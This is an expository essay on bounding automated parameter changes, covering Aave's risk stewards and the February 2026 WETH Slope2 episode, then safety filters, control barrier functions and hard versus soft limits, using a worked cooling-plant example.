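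Suppose a borrower has a health factor of 1.02 and the threshold for their loan is 90%. Cutting the threshold by 2 points would lower the health factor to 0.997 and expose the borrower to liquidation, even though no price had moved. With cuts of 0.5 points, the borrower would be exposed at the fourth cut, nine days after the first. With cuts of 0.1 points, it would take 18 cuts over 51 days, giving the borrower plenty of time to repay. The tolerable excursion here is about 1.8 points, and it depends on the loans, not the proposer.

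Aave nevertheless changed its limits mostly according to how much it trusted the proposer. BGD Labs kept the first limits tight, at 5 points for Slope2 and 0.25 points for the liquidation threshold, so as to "not deposit too much trust to start with". In February 2025, ACI's *[ARFC] Risk Steward Parameter Updates Phase 3* (2025), from a group active in Aave's governance, cited several months of successful operation and proposed raising the limits to 20 and 2 points, with the waiting times unchanged. ACI's final version reduced the step for the liquidation threshold to 0.5 points. The reduction was sensible, because months without an accident are evidence about the quality of the proposals but poor evidence about how large an error borrowers could survive.

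### The proposal to halve some waiting times

The shorter waiting times in the table come from LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* (2026), listed in LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* for June 2026 as part of that month's work. LlamaRisk had been lowering caps to just above current use, so that Aave's exposure to any one asset could not grow much before somebody reviewed it. But a cap close to demand soon fills up, and the next increase might then have to wait 72 hours, so the caps had begun to block ordinary growth as well as dangerous growth.

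LlamaRisk therefore proposed a 36-hour wait for six settings that control caps and interest rates. It kept the wait at 72 hours for the collateral settings and price caps, because changing them affects existing loans more, and did not change any step bounds. One supporter on Aave's forum wrote that this would speed up responses "without expanding the existing risk boundaries". That is true of a single step, but halving the wait would double the maximum rate of change.

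The proposal seems to have passed. Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) lists a proposal of the same name, number 511, among those its team reviewed in August at the final, binding stage. It also mentions a configuration change to the Risk Steward, made with LlamaRisk. That change is probably the shorter waiting time, though this does not confirm that the vote passed.

### Where repeated steps lead

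A step bound and a waiting time limit how fast a value can change, but not how far it can eventually move. With a relative bound, it can move very far, because each step starts from a larger value than the last. For example, if a cap can rise by 100% every 72 hours and nothing else sets a ceiling, it can double ten times in 30 days and end 1,024 times as large. Halving the waiting time to 36 hours squares that growth, because the cap can then double twenty times and end about a million times as large.

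| Bound on each step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% relative | 1,024 times the starting value | 1,048,576 times |
| 30% relative | 13.8 times | 190 times |
| 0.5 points absolute | 5 points higher | 10 points higher |

The cap would exceed the number of tokens in existence long before it rose a millionfold, and would then no longer limit anything. Nobody at Aave would knowingly allow this, and people who watch the public notices would presumably object, but those safeguards are separate from the two bounds.

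Ordinary use already shows this compounding on a small scale. On 25 June 2026, a LlamaRisk *Risk Stewards* notice recommended raising the supply cap for USDe, a token that tracks the dollar, from 430 million to 516 million. By the notice of 18 July, the cap was 751.2 million and LlamaRisk recommended 902 million, more than twice the cap 23 days earlier. LlamaRisk recommended raising another token's cap even faster, from 25 million to 50 million on 15 July and to 75 million a week later. Deposits had almost filled the caps each time, so these increases met real demand, but a faulty proposer could have proposed the same increases without any.

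The rule for the step needs a small change for relative bounds, because the steps multiply. If *r* is the bound and *F* the largest tolerable multiple of the starting value, then

(1 + *r*)^(⌊*D*/*d*⌋ + 1) ≤ *F*

Suppose that people take a week to detect and reverse a wrong cap. With a 72-hour waiting time, the cap can take three wrong steps in that week and grow eightfold. With a 36-hour waiting time, it can take five and grow 32-fold. To keep the limit at eightfold with the shorter waiting time, Aave would have to reduce the step from 100% to about 52%. But if people reliably detect and reverse a wrong cap within 36 hours, only one wrong step is possible with either waiting time, so the shorter one doesn't change how far the cap can grow. The case for LlamaRisk's proposal therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody would spot a wrong cap, and the proposal contains no estimate of this.

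A range would limit where a setting can end up. This works well for the cooling plant, where 10 °C is a sensible maximum this year and next, but less well for a cap in a growing market, because a ceiling high enough for next year is too loose today. The alternative is a *cumulative budget*, a limit on the total change over a longer period. Aave could decide, for example, that no cap may more than quadruple in 30 days without a vote. A proposer could still double a cap twice in the first week, but would then have to wait or ask the voters before raising it further.

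The engineer has to decide whether the budget is net or gross. A net budget compares the new value with the value at the start of the period, so a rise of 2 °C followed by a fall of 2 °C uses none of it. A gross budget adds up all movements, so the same two changes use 4 °C. A net budget is the right choice for limiting drift. A gross budget limits back-and-forth changes, which might wear out the plant's valves, but it can also leave the adviser with no budget for a needed correction.

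### Different speeds for different proposers

Under Chaos Labs' *[ARFC-Addendum]: Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), Aave's automated engine may raise a cap by at most 30% at a time, while people may raise it by 100%. When the specification was published, the engine had made 140 updates in markets with more than $3.5 billion of deposits.

The addendum also bars the engine from changing the caps of assets that Aave has listed for fewer than 30 days, because early demand is a poor guide to later demand. The engine may not change caps below $5 million either, partly because small markets move quickly and Chaos Labs thought that steps of 30% might be too small to keep up. People, who can take larger steps, adjust those caps instead. The engine also may not raise caps for assets that serve as collateral only in the special mode for closely related assets.

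The rule also implies smaller steps for the engine. If no person examines a proposal before it takes effect, an error probably takes longer to detect, so *D* is larger and the step should be smaller. An engine can also repeat the same error in every market on the same day, which a person working through the markets one at a time is less likely to do.

A smaller step limit can accidentally allow faster change if the waiting time is also shorter. For Slope2, the engine could move the setting 4 points every 8 hours, and people could move it 20 points every 72 hours. Nine of the engine's steps fit into 72 hours, so it could move the setting 36 points in that time, almost twice as far as people could. This may have been intended, because the engine existed to respond quickly, but anyone comparing two sets of limits should still convert them to the same period first.

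People do use the larger step they are allowed. In February 2026, Chaos Labs (2026) recommended raising Slope2 by 6 points at once in a market where the engine was not yet active. The engine would have needed two steps to make the same change.

### Faster towards safety than away from it

The limits can also differ by direction. If colder water only makes the room safer, the plant's engineers could let the adviser lower the temperature by 2 °C in one step but limit each rise to 0.5 °C. The drawback is slow recovery from false alarms. Reversing a needless 2 °C drop takes four steps and an hour, and the plant uses extra electricity in the meantime.

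A relative bound of 100% on a cap already favours cuts, since one step can at most double the cap but can cut it almost to zero. A cap cut by half can return in a single step, but a cap cut to 1 needs twenty doublings to reach a million, which takes about two months at 72 hours a step. A *Risk Stewards* notice of April 2026 recommended cuts across many markets after a crisis, with the aim of keeping "the path back to higher caps short".

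*Timelocks* raise the same question of direction. A timelock delays an accepted change before it takes effect, whereas a waiting time follows a change. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* proposed a one-day timelock for changes that people make through the Risk Steward, during which a second firm could cancel them. An error caught in that day causes no excursion. To keep the total at three days, the proposal shortened the waiting time to two. The timelock would also have delayed emergency cuts to caps, so the proposal created a separate route for an emergency committee to cut caps immediately.

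This only works if everyone agrees which direction is safe. Lowering a liquidation threshold protects lenders but endangers borrowers. A drug that raises blood pressure can do harm if its dose rises or falls too fast. In such cases, it seems better to bound changes in both directions and give a person a quick way to exceed the bounds. LlamaRisk and Chaos Labs disagreed about which direction was safe for Slope2.

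### When a bound is too tight

A tight bound can keep a proposer from responding to a real emergency. It can also hold back one of two values that have to move together, as in the wstETH liquidations of March 2026, which a later section describes.

Slope2 matters when almost all of an asset's deposits are out on loan. Aave calls the share on loan the utilisation. As it nears 100%, depositors can no longer withdraw their money, so Aave raises the interest rate steeply beyond a chosen point, the kink, to persuade borrowers to repay. With a base rate of zero, the rate for a utilisation *u* above the kink *k* is

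Slope1 + Slope2 × (*u* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

For WETH, a form of the cryptocurrency ether, Slope2 was fixed at 20%. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* argued that such a steep rise can backfire because many borrowers work with margins of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. A sudden jump in the rate drives them all to unwind their positions at once, which can depress the price of their collateral. Chaos Labs proposed an engine that would start from a low Slope2 and multiply it by exp(*g* × *φ* × Δ*t*) at each update while utilisation stayed above the kink. Here *φ* is (*u* − *k*) / (1 − *k*), Δ*t* is the time since the last update, and *g* is a growth rate that Chaos Labs chose with simulations. Below the kink, Slope2 would decay. The proposal also called for a floor and a ceiling.

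Before the launch, LlamaRisk's *Chaos Labs Risk Stewards* objected that a limit of 4 points every 8 hours might be too low in a crisis, since nobody yet knew how borrowers would react to the steps, and suggested 6 to 8 points instead. LlamaRisk's earlier study of repayments supports this concern. Borrowers seemed to repay in waves when the rate crossed particular levels, such as 4% for WETH, so several small steps below such a level might achieve nothing. The engine went live with the 4-point limit, and Chaos Labs kept the same limits when it later extended the engine to Arbitrum, Base and Avalanche, three other blockchains on which Aave runs.

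In February 2026, utilisation of WETH passed the kink twice. The times and values below come from LlamaRisk's *Retro*, a review of the episode.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Slope2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | Utilisation passes the kink at 92% | 8.0% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | With utilisation at 95.42%, the first change is a cut | 6.5% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | First rise | 8.36% |
| 7 February, 11:00 | Second rise | 9.75% |
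| 7 February, 15:00 | Chaos Labs' staff move the kink to 94% | 9.75% |
| 13 February, 11:00 | Last of several cuts | 6.73% |
| 14 February, 15:00 | Utilisation passes the new kink | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | Utilisation peaks at 99.85% and the interest rate at 9.01% | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | First rise since the second breach | 9.15% |

LlamaRisk pointed out that the old fixed Slope2 would have allowed a rate of up to 22.45%, and suggested that the limit of 4 points every 8 hours might have slowed the engine down. The figures mostly don't support that explanation. The largest change in the table is 2.42 points, so the step bound never blocked a move of the size the engine submitted. The waiting time can explain an 8-hour gap, such as the one between the two rises on 7 February, but not the 43 hours between the second breach and the next rise. The limit would have allowed six changes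 in that time, for a total of 24 points.

Two steps of 4 points were possible between the second breach and the peak 11 hours later. They would have raised Slope2 to 14.73% and the interest rate at the peak to about 16.8%. With LlamaRisk's upper figure of 8 points, two steps could have raised Slope2 to 22.73%, above its old value. The tighter bound therefore ruled out returning Slope2 to its old value before the peak, but this had no effect in practice because the engine took neither step.

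Chaos Labs replied that most of this was deliberate. It had lowered Slope2 to 6.5% because the returns from staking ether (locking it up to help run the Ethereum network in exchange for a reward) were falling, and it had slowed the engine's growth during the second spike because higher rates might have made borrowers rush to close their positions. It attributed the long periods without a change partly to a threshold inside the engine, which suppresses very small updates because the limits allow so few updates. A waiting time could plausibly have this indirect effect, since a trivial change starts the same 8-hour wait as a large one and can therefore delay a more useful change. The threshold could explain the 97 hours without a change after 7 February, when utilisation was near the kink, but it could hardly explain the lack of changes when utilisation was at 99.85%.

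Chaos Labs also argued that the outcome was good. Depositors had withdrawn more than 600,000 ether since 2 February, while borrowers' debts fell by only about 340,000, and Aave suffered no losses from the high utilisation. LlamaRisk thought the shortage had probably lasted longer than it would have under the old rate. Neither firm can show what a higher rate would have done. On 6 February the rate passed 4%, the level at which LlamaRisk had earlier seen repayments jump, and utilisation was still above 92% a day later. This is weak evidence about the effect of higher rates because it comes from one episode in a falling market.

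The published design described bounds "enforced mechanically, not heuristically", and LlamaRisk took 8% to be the floor for WETH's Slope2. In mid-February, Slope2 then spent 125 consecutive hours below 8%. Chaos Labs answered that 8% was a starting value it could adjust, not a limit of the protocol. In effect, the Risk Steward checked step sizes and waiting times, while any minimum was a setting inside the engine. A cut from 8% to 6.5% passed because it was a change of only 1.5 points. If Aave's voters wanted a floor of 8%, they needed to put it in the Risk Steward, where neither the engine nor its operator could change it.

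A forum participant asked Chaos Labs for a full timeline with the engine's internal settings, because the reason each change did or did not happen cannot be determined from the public Slope2 values. Chaos Labs had promised more timely reports on those settings, but not a full account of the episode. A log of the value the engine would have chosen without limits and the value it submitted for each update would have made it simple to separate the effects of the bound from those of the engine.

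## Computing limits that depend on the current state

The cooling plant's range and step bound are the same whether the room is at 22 °C or at 26.9 °C. To set a limit that depends on the room, the engineer needs a model of how the room responds to the water. Suppose the room temperature *T* changes with the water temperature *w* in each 15-minute interval as follows, where the error *e* lies between −0.1 and 0.1 °C:

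*T*(next) = *T* + 0.5 × (*w* − 8) + *e*

Water at 10 °C can then warm the room by up to 1.1 °C in one interval. This is harmless in a room at 24 °C, but it could warm a room from 26.5 °C to 27.6 °C, above the maximum of 27 °C. A fixed ceiling of 10 °C is therefore too high for a warm room. A fixed ceiling that was safe for every room up to 27 °C would have to be 7.8 °C, the highest water temperature at which the room cannot warm. With that ceiling, the plant would waste electricity whenever the room was cool.

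### Verified safe actions

Krasowski and colleagues define a function that looks at the state *x* and a proposed action *a* and returns 1 if the action is verified as safe and 0 otherwise. In essence, *v*(*x*, *a*) = 1 only if every state *x*′ that may follow

- is within the safety limits, and
- has at least one permitted action *a*′ with *v*(*x*′, *a*′) = 1.

The second condition is necessary because a system can be within its limits and still have no way to stay there. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The *safe set* contains only the states from which at least one verified action exists, so it excludes this one.

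The definition refers to itself, so a program cannot evaluate it directly. One solution is to calculate in advance a set of states, each with a permitted action that keeps every possible next state in the set. The check then only has to test whether every possible next state under the proposed action is in the set. Another solution is to find, for each proposal, a plan that ends in a state where the system can safely remain. Because the calculations are approximate, both methods may refuse some safe actions, but they must never approve an unsafe one.

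The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in the safe set, so it has at least one verified action, and the validation layer lets only verified actions through. Every state that may follow a verified action is within the limits and also has a verified action, so the same argument applies to every later proposal.

The model used in this argument can be much simpler than the real system, but its error term must be large enough to cover whatever the model leaves out. The measurements must also be correct, or the calculation must allow for their errors. The system must also start in the safe set, because the induction does not show that a system outside the set will return to it.

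### Looking ahead in the cooling plant

The room is at 26.5 °C and the water at 8.4 °C. A check that looks only one interval ahead requires

26.5 + 0.5 × (*w* − 8) + 0.1 ≤ 27,

so it permits water up to 8.8 °C. Suppose the adviser proposes 8.8 °C and the error is as bad as the model allows. After 15 minutes, the room is at exactly 27 °C. To stop it warming further, the plant now needs water at 7.8 °C, but the step bound allows a drop of only 0.5 °C, to 8.3 °C. The room can therefore reach 27.25 °C.

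To avoid this, the engineer calculates the effect of the proposal followed by the steepest descent that the step bound permits. The water temperatures are then *w*, *w* − 0.5, *w* − 1 and so on. Adding up the worst-case changes gives one condition for each interval:

| After | Highest possible room temperature | Largest *w* that keeps it at or below 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 26.5 + 0.5(*w* − 8) + 0.1 | 8.80 °C |
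| 2 intervals | 26.5 + (*w* − 8) − 0.05 | 8.55 °C |
| 3 intervals | 26.5 + 1.5(*w* − 8) − 0.45 | 8.63 °C |
| 4 intervals | 26.5 + 2(*w* − 8) − 1.1 | 8.80 °C |

The proposal must meet every condition, so the limit is 8.55 °C, rounded down to 8.5 °C because the plant's settings use one decimal place. The second interval sets this limit because the water is still too warm then, although its temperature is already falling. After that, the room begins to cool.

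Repeating the calculation for other room temperatures gives tighter limits as the room warms. The table shows the warmest available setting that each check allows, before applying the step bound on the proposal.

| Room temperature now | Looking one interval ahead | Looking along the steepest descent |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 10.0 °C | 10.0 °C |
| 25 °C | 10.0 °C | 9.5 °C |
| 26 °C | 9.8 °C | 8.9 °C |
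| 26.5 °C | 8.8 °C | 8.5 °C |
| 26.8 °C | 8.2 °C | 8.2 °C |
| 27 °C | 7.8 °C | 7.8 °C |

A step bound also slows recovery, so the safety calculation has to include it. If the water could fall by 1 °C or more per interval, 8.8 °C would be safe at 26.5 °C, which strengthens the case for allowing larger steps towards colder water.

The state here is the room temperature and the current water setting. A room at 27 °C is in the safe set if the water is at 8.3 °C, because the next setting can be 7.8 °C. If the water is at 8.4 °C, the same room is outside the safe set, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

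### Shields built from a formal model

A *shield* checks actions against a formally stated safety rule, using a model with a finite number of states. For the cooling plant, an engineer could round the room temperature up to the next tenth of a degree between 20 and 27 °C, which gives 71 values. Combined with the 41 water settings, this makes 2,911 states.

A program starts with all of these states and removes each one from which no permitted setting is certain to keep the room at or below 27 °C. This first pass removes the state with the room at 27 °C and the water at 8.4 °C. The next pass removes each state from which every permitted setting might lead to a removed state, and the program repeats this step until a pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the safe set, and the program can store the permitted settings for each of them in a table, so the check in service is only a lookup.

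Shields become harder to compute as the number of states grows. If the plant's model also needed 20 values for the outdoor temperature, the table would grow to 58,220 states. More complicated rules, such as "never restart the chiller until the pump has run", also require more computation. Krasowski and colleagues note that for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, the computation done beforehand can grow exponentially with the number of states. Shields therefore suit small systems, or large ones that an engineer can describe with a few coarse variables.

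Exact methods for continuous variables have the same problem. One such method computes the safe set by dynamic programming, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts its limit at six state variables.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, *h*, gives each state a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then limits how quickly the system may use up the margin. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give a simple form of the condition for systems that act at regular intervals:

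*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *q*) × *h*(current state), with 0 < *q* ≤ 1

With *q* = 1, the system may use the whole margin in one step but may not cross the edge. With *q* = 0.2, it may use at most a fifth of the remaining margin per step, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently.

The obvious choice for the room is *h* = 27 − *T*, which is currently 0.5. With the worst error, the condition becomes *w* ≤ 7.8 + *q*, so the upper limit on *w* is 8.8 °C for *q* = 1, 8.3 °C for *q* = 0.5 and 8.05 °C for *q* = 0.25.

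At *q* = 1, this is the same as the one-interval check and fails for the same reason. The function 27 − *T* is then not a barrier function, because the definition requires every state in the safe set to have a permitted action that meets the condition, and a room at 27 °C with water at 8.8 °C has none. A smaller *q* can solve the problem. With *q* = 0.25 and a room between 23 and 27 °C, water that meets the condition at one proposal never has to fall by more than 0.5 °C to meet it at the next. But when the room is at 26.5 °C, the water could then be no warmer than 8.05 °C, which is half a degree colder than necessary.

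A better approach is to build the step bound into the margin. Let *h* be 27 minus the highest room temperature that could occur if the water began its steepest permitted descent now. With this *h*, that descent always meets the condition, and *q* = 1 gives the look-ahead limit of 8.55 °C. An engineer who wants gentler intervention can choose *q* = 0.5, which gives a limit of about 8.3 °C.

*Power System CBFs* (2026) reports a larger example, a simulated 39-node network under a moderate voltage disturbance. The filter reduced the worst violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it, because it could adjust the controls only within a narrow band.

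Finding a valid *h* is usually the hard part. Wabersich and colleagues derive one directly from a safe set when the system's model is linear and the set is convex (without dents or holes). Their function measures how far the set could shrink around its centre before the current state lay on its edge. They still have to find the set, but approximations make this manageable. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, an approximate set took about one second to compute, while a classical method had not finished computing an exact one after 24 hours.

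The researchers tested the filter on a real electric motor turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute. The state was a pair of currents, and the proposal was a pair of voltages that changed abruptly during the test. The controller needed a decision every 150 microseconds, too little time for most optimisation programs, so they solved the problem beforehand and stored the answer as simple formulas for 127 regions. The longest possible calculation took 28.04 microseconds. Lower values of *q* produced earlier and smoother corrections, as expected from the theory. The filter can also steer a system back from outside the safe set, but they tested this only in the pendulum simulation, because another control loop kept the motor's currents inside the set throughout.

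A robot operating electrical switches needs limits that change with the task as well as the state, because it has to touch one switch without touching its neighbour. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier filter for a humanoid robot whose arms follow a person's movements. Before each session, a camera on the robot's head maps the scene. The operator picks the target, and the filter keeps the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch. The operator reported success in 10 of 12 rounds on the physical robot, and the tool never moved the wrong switch. In simulation, all nine runs with the filter finished safely, compared with five of nine without it. The samples are small, but the results show that a limit can move with the target and leave safe commands unchanged.

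The robot's map also shows why measurements must be correct. The camera builds the map once, with the robot standing still, so it is accurate only while nothing in the scene moves.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* looks for a plan that begins with the proposal, or with something close to it, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If the filter finds such a plan, it passes the first action and plans again at the next proposal. Otherwise, it continues with the plan from the previous interval, which is still valid if the model is right.

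The look-ahead calculation for the cooling plant is a small filter of this kind. Its plan is always the steepest descent, and its terminal set contains every state with the room at or below 27 °C and the water at or below 7.8 °C, because water that cold keeps the room from warming even in the worst case. A general filter searches for a plan instead of using a fixed one. Searching adds little when there is only one control, but a plant that also adjusted its pumps might have safe plans that a fixed descent would miss.

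The terminal set can be simple. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* uses a simulated car that is safe once it has stopped. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by braking, and approves the action if the car stops without violating a limit. This avoids computing the full safe set, which would be impractical because the car's tasks have more than 40 observed quantities.

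Predicting further ahead can also make a filter less restrictive. In a simulation in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), two rooms had to stay at or below 26 °C while two others had a target of 20 °C. A filter that predicted 40 steps ahead and one that made no predictions both kept the first two rooms within the limit, but the predictive filter brought the other two closer to their target.

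Checking actions with a short prediction gives much weaker assurance of safety. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a filter that tests candidate steering movements over a short stretch of simulated road. In ordinary tests it made almost no difference. When the researchers started the vehicle up to 4.2 metres from its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. Some of those starts may have been unrecoverable with any filter. The paper presents the filter as a practical aid, not a safety certificate.

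### Learned safety layers

The methods so far need somebody to write a model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned one from data instead, with data-centre cooling as one of their motivating cases. Their neural network predicts how strongly each part of the action *a* will affect a safety measurement *c*, such as a temperature:

*c*(next) ≈ *c*(now) + *g*(state) · *a*

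The network outputs the sensitivities *g*. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a few arithmetic operations can find the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps *c* below its limit, if at most one limit is active at a time.

Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to avoid the edges of a region. Agents with the safety layer never broke a limit in any of ten training runs per task, whereas agents trained with penalties broke limits in a significant share of episodes. When the researchers instead held one random action fixed throughout each of the network's training episodes, the network predicted better but the safety layer performed worse. Plants whose records contain only cautious, repetitive operation may have the same problem.

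The layer predicts only one step ahead. Even with a perfect model of the cooling plant and an allowance for the 0.1 °C error, it would correct the proposed 9.2 °C to 8.8 °C, the same setting that can take the room to 27.25 °C. Dalal and colleagues expect their method to work where actions have short-term effects and the operator leaves some slack below the true limit. In their simulations, the layer began to act before the ball reached the edge. The cooling plant would need a lot of slack. If the water is at 10 °C when the room reaches the cap, the room can warm by another 1.9 °C while the water cools, so the cap would have to be 25.1 °C.

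More recent systems use learned models to predict further ahead. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate whether a car can stay on its track for the next 12 seconds, given its motion, the track's shape and an assumed amount of tyre grip. At each decision, a safety filter uses the network to test 129 possible inputs and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's. If none is acceptable, a separately learned recovery policy takes over.

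The researchers tested this on a full-sized car, driven either by a professional told to approach the edge or by an autonomous racing controller. The car stayed within the corridor in every session, even though its acceleration reached about 1 g. However, they measured the distance to the edge from the car's centre of gravity and made no allowance for its width, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation. In simulation, the filter also kept the car within the corridor on 11 tracks not used in its training. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for filters trained specifically for those tracks.

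A similar learned filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) slowed a test car before a turn instead of waiting until the car reached the edge. Each decision took about 3 milliseconds to compute.

These results are encouraging, but Sahin and colleagues describe their network as uncertified because a learned estimate of the safe set can be wrong in untested states. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to close this gap by learning the parameters of an optimisation problem whose fixed structure still allows a formal proof of safety. The proof does not yet cover uncertainty in the system, which is where a real plant would most need it.

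### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model and a formal rule | Holds for every state in the model | Can be very large beforehand; a lookup in service |
| Control barrier function | A valid *h* that accounts for the limits on actions | Holds while *h* is valid and the error stays within its bound | A small optimisation per proposal; at most 28 microseconds on the motor |
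| Predictive safety filter | A model, a terminal set and an optimiser | Holds if the plans allow for the largest error | A full plan per proposal, usually the most work in service |
| Learned safety layer | Varied data, and tests of the result | Usually none beyond the tests | A few operations for a linear layer; about 3 milliseconds for a network in a car |

Computing time determines the choice of method for a motor, but a cooling plant has 15 minutes between proposals, so even a slow predictive filter would finish in time. The plant's engineers should therefore choose a method by the guarantee it provides and the effort of building its model. With two state variables and one control, the look-ahead formula or a table of permitted settings is enough, and a reviewer can check either by hand. A learned layer makes more sense where nobody can write an adequate model, preferably alongside fixed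 limits.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the model, and a real building is never identical to its model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of a learned heating controller in an occupied house. The controller saved an estimated 20.9% of the heat pump's energy, but the occupants reported discomfort three times, and the paper lists mismatches between the modelled and true states and actions among the difficulties. Such field tests are still rare; *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had reached a real building.

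Engineers can respond by increasing the error margin. If the error in the cooling plant could be 0.2 °C per interval instead of 0.1 °C, the limit at 26.5 °C would fall from 8.55 to 8.35 °C. With an error of 0.5 °C, the limit would be 7.75 °C, which the plant could not reach in one step from its current 8.4 °C. The present state would be outside the safe set, and the check would reject every setting. A margin large enough for any conceivable error would make the adviser useless, so engineers have to justify a smaller one.

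Krasowski and colleagues point to *conformance checking*, which tests whether a model's predictions, with their margins, include everything engineers have recorded on the real system. The check cannot cover events that have never happened, such as the first day with twice as many machines in the room.

When an error has no natural maximum, the guarantee is a probability. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out which assumptions support which guarantee, and warn that some probabilistic models are overconfident if their basic form is wrong. The probability also has to cover the whole time the system is in service. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a controller for three simulated rooms that stays within its limits for 50 steps with a probability of at least 0.95. At one step every 15 minutes, that is 12.5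 hours. None of 500 simulated runs of 100 steps left the limits, so the true probability is probably much higher, but the proven figure would guarantee almost nothing over a whole year.

A second defence is to check the model while the plant runs. With the room at 26.5 °C and the water at 8.5 °C, the model predicts a reading between 26.65 and 26.85 °C after 15 minutes. If the reading is 26.95 °C, the error is larger than the assumed maximum, and the limits calculated from the model are no longer reliable. This check takes little computation and would detect a sudden increase in load. It would miss slow sensor drift, because the same sensor supplies both the starting temperature and the later reading.

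The system also needs a fallback for when the check fails or no action is safe. Dalal and colleagues assume that a conservative but less efficient policy takes over near the limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests from 2022 in which a learned adviser recommended set points for the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. Whenever the adviser had no safe action, control returned to the buildings' existing rules. The reported savings were still 9% and 13% at the two sites.

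A fallback is useful only if it starts early enough. Suppose extra machines warm the plant's room by a further 0.2 °C per interval, which produces the reading of 26.95 °C. The model check detects the error at once and the water temperature starts falling at its fastest rate, but the room still reaches 27.15 °C. If the engineer had calculated the limits for a maximum of 26.5 °C instead of 27 °C, the same extra heat would have brought a room at 26 °C to 26.65 °C. The half-degree margin uses some extra electricity every day, but it gives the fallback time to work when the model is wrong.

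## Choosing between hard limits, soft limits and adjustable limits

With the room at 26.5 °C, the look-ahead calculation limits the plant's water to 8.5 °C. An operator may know something that isn't in the model, such as that a contractor is about to switch off half the machines. The engineer has to decide whether the operator may then set 9 °C anyway, and separately whether the plant's manager may change the limit for everyone next month.

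People often merge the two by asking only how strict a limit should be. But a limit can combine either answer to one question with either answer to the other:

| | Nobody on site can change the value | Authorised people can change the value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: the user cannot override it | A factory-set cut-out that stops the chiller before its water freezes | The water range of 6 to 10 °C |
| Soft: the user can override it | A factory-set warning that a filter needs cleaning | A warning when the room passes 26 °C |

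An engineer who takes "hard" to mean "permanent" may choose a soft limit only because the right value will change next year, when a hard limit with a change procedure would work better. The opposite mistake is to let users edit a hard limit whenever it blocks them, which in effect makes it a soft limit that gives no warning.

A soft limit also works only if someone reads the warning. In the cooling plant, a controller carries out the adviser's proposals directly, so a soft limit has no effect unless the system holds the proposal until an operator responds.

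### Five considerations

The choice usually depends most on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. Hospitals apply this test to smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein and compare each programmed dose with limits in the hospital's *drug library*. On the pumps described in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, hard limits apply to doses that would be toxic or likely to harm the patient. Soft limits apply to doses outside the accepted range and leave the decision to the clinician.

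A hard limit also requires reasonable certainty about the threshold. A dose that is too high for most patients may be right for one who has become tolerant to the drug, but nobody needs a hundred times the usual dose. When the threshold is uncertain, it is therefore often better to set the hard limit further out than to omit it.

A hard limit will often block users if they regularly have good reasons to exceed it. But if harm follows faster than a person can react, a soft limit offers little protection, because a user who dismisses the warning by mistake has no time to correct the error.

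The right value may also change over time, which determines how easily people should be able to adjust the limit, but not whether it should be hard or soft. A ceiling set for a trading desk that handles $50 million orders will obstruct the same desk once it handles $500 million orders. If the right value changes from hour to hour, a committee can't update it fast enough, and the limit should depend on the state of the system.

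| Control | Harm if a wrong value passes | Certainty about the threshold | Legitimate exceptions | Time to react | Drift of the right value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose of a drug that raises blood pressure | Severe, perhaps permanent | High, if set well above normal use | Rare | Minutes or less | Slow | Hard; a hospital committee may adjust it |
| Warning dose of the same drug | Usually moderate | Low, because patients differ | Common | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Soft; adjustable after review of the alerts |
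| Total value of a trading order | A large loss that nobody can reverse | High, if set well above normal business | Rare | Seconds | Grows with the business | Hard; adjustable by risk staff, not traders |
| Step bound on the plant's water | Machines overheat | Fairly high, from a calculation | Rare but urgent | Up to 40 minutes | Changes with load and alarms | Hard for the adviser, with an exemption for the operator |
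| Comfort setting in an office | Mild discomfort | Low, because tastes differ | Common | Hours | Changes with the season | Soft; the occupants may adjust it |

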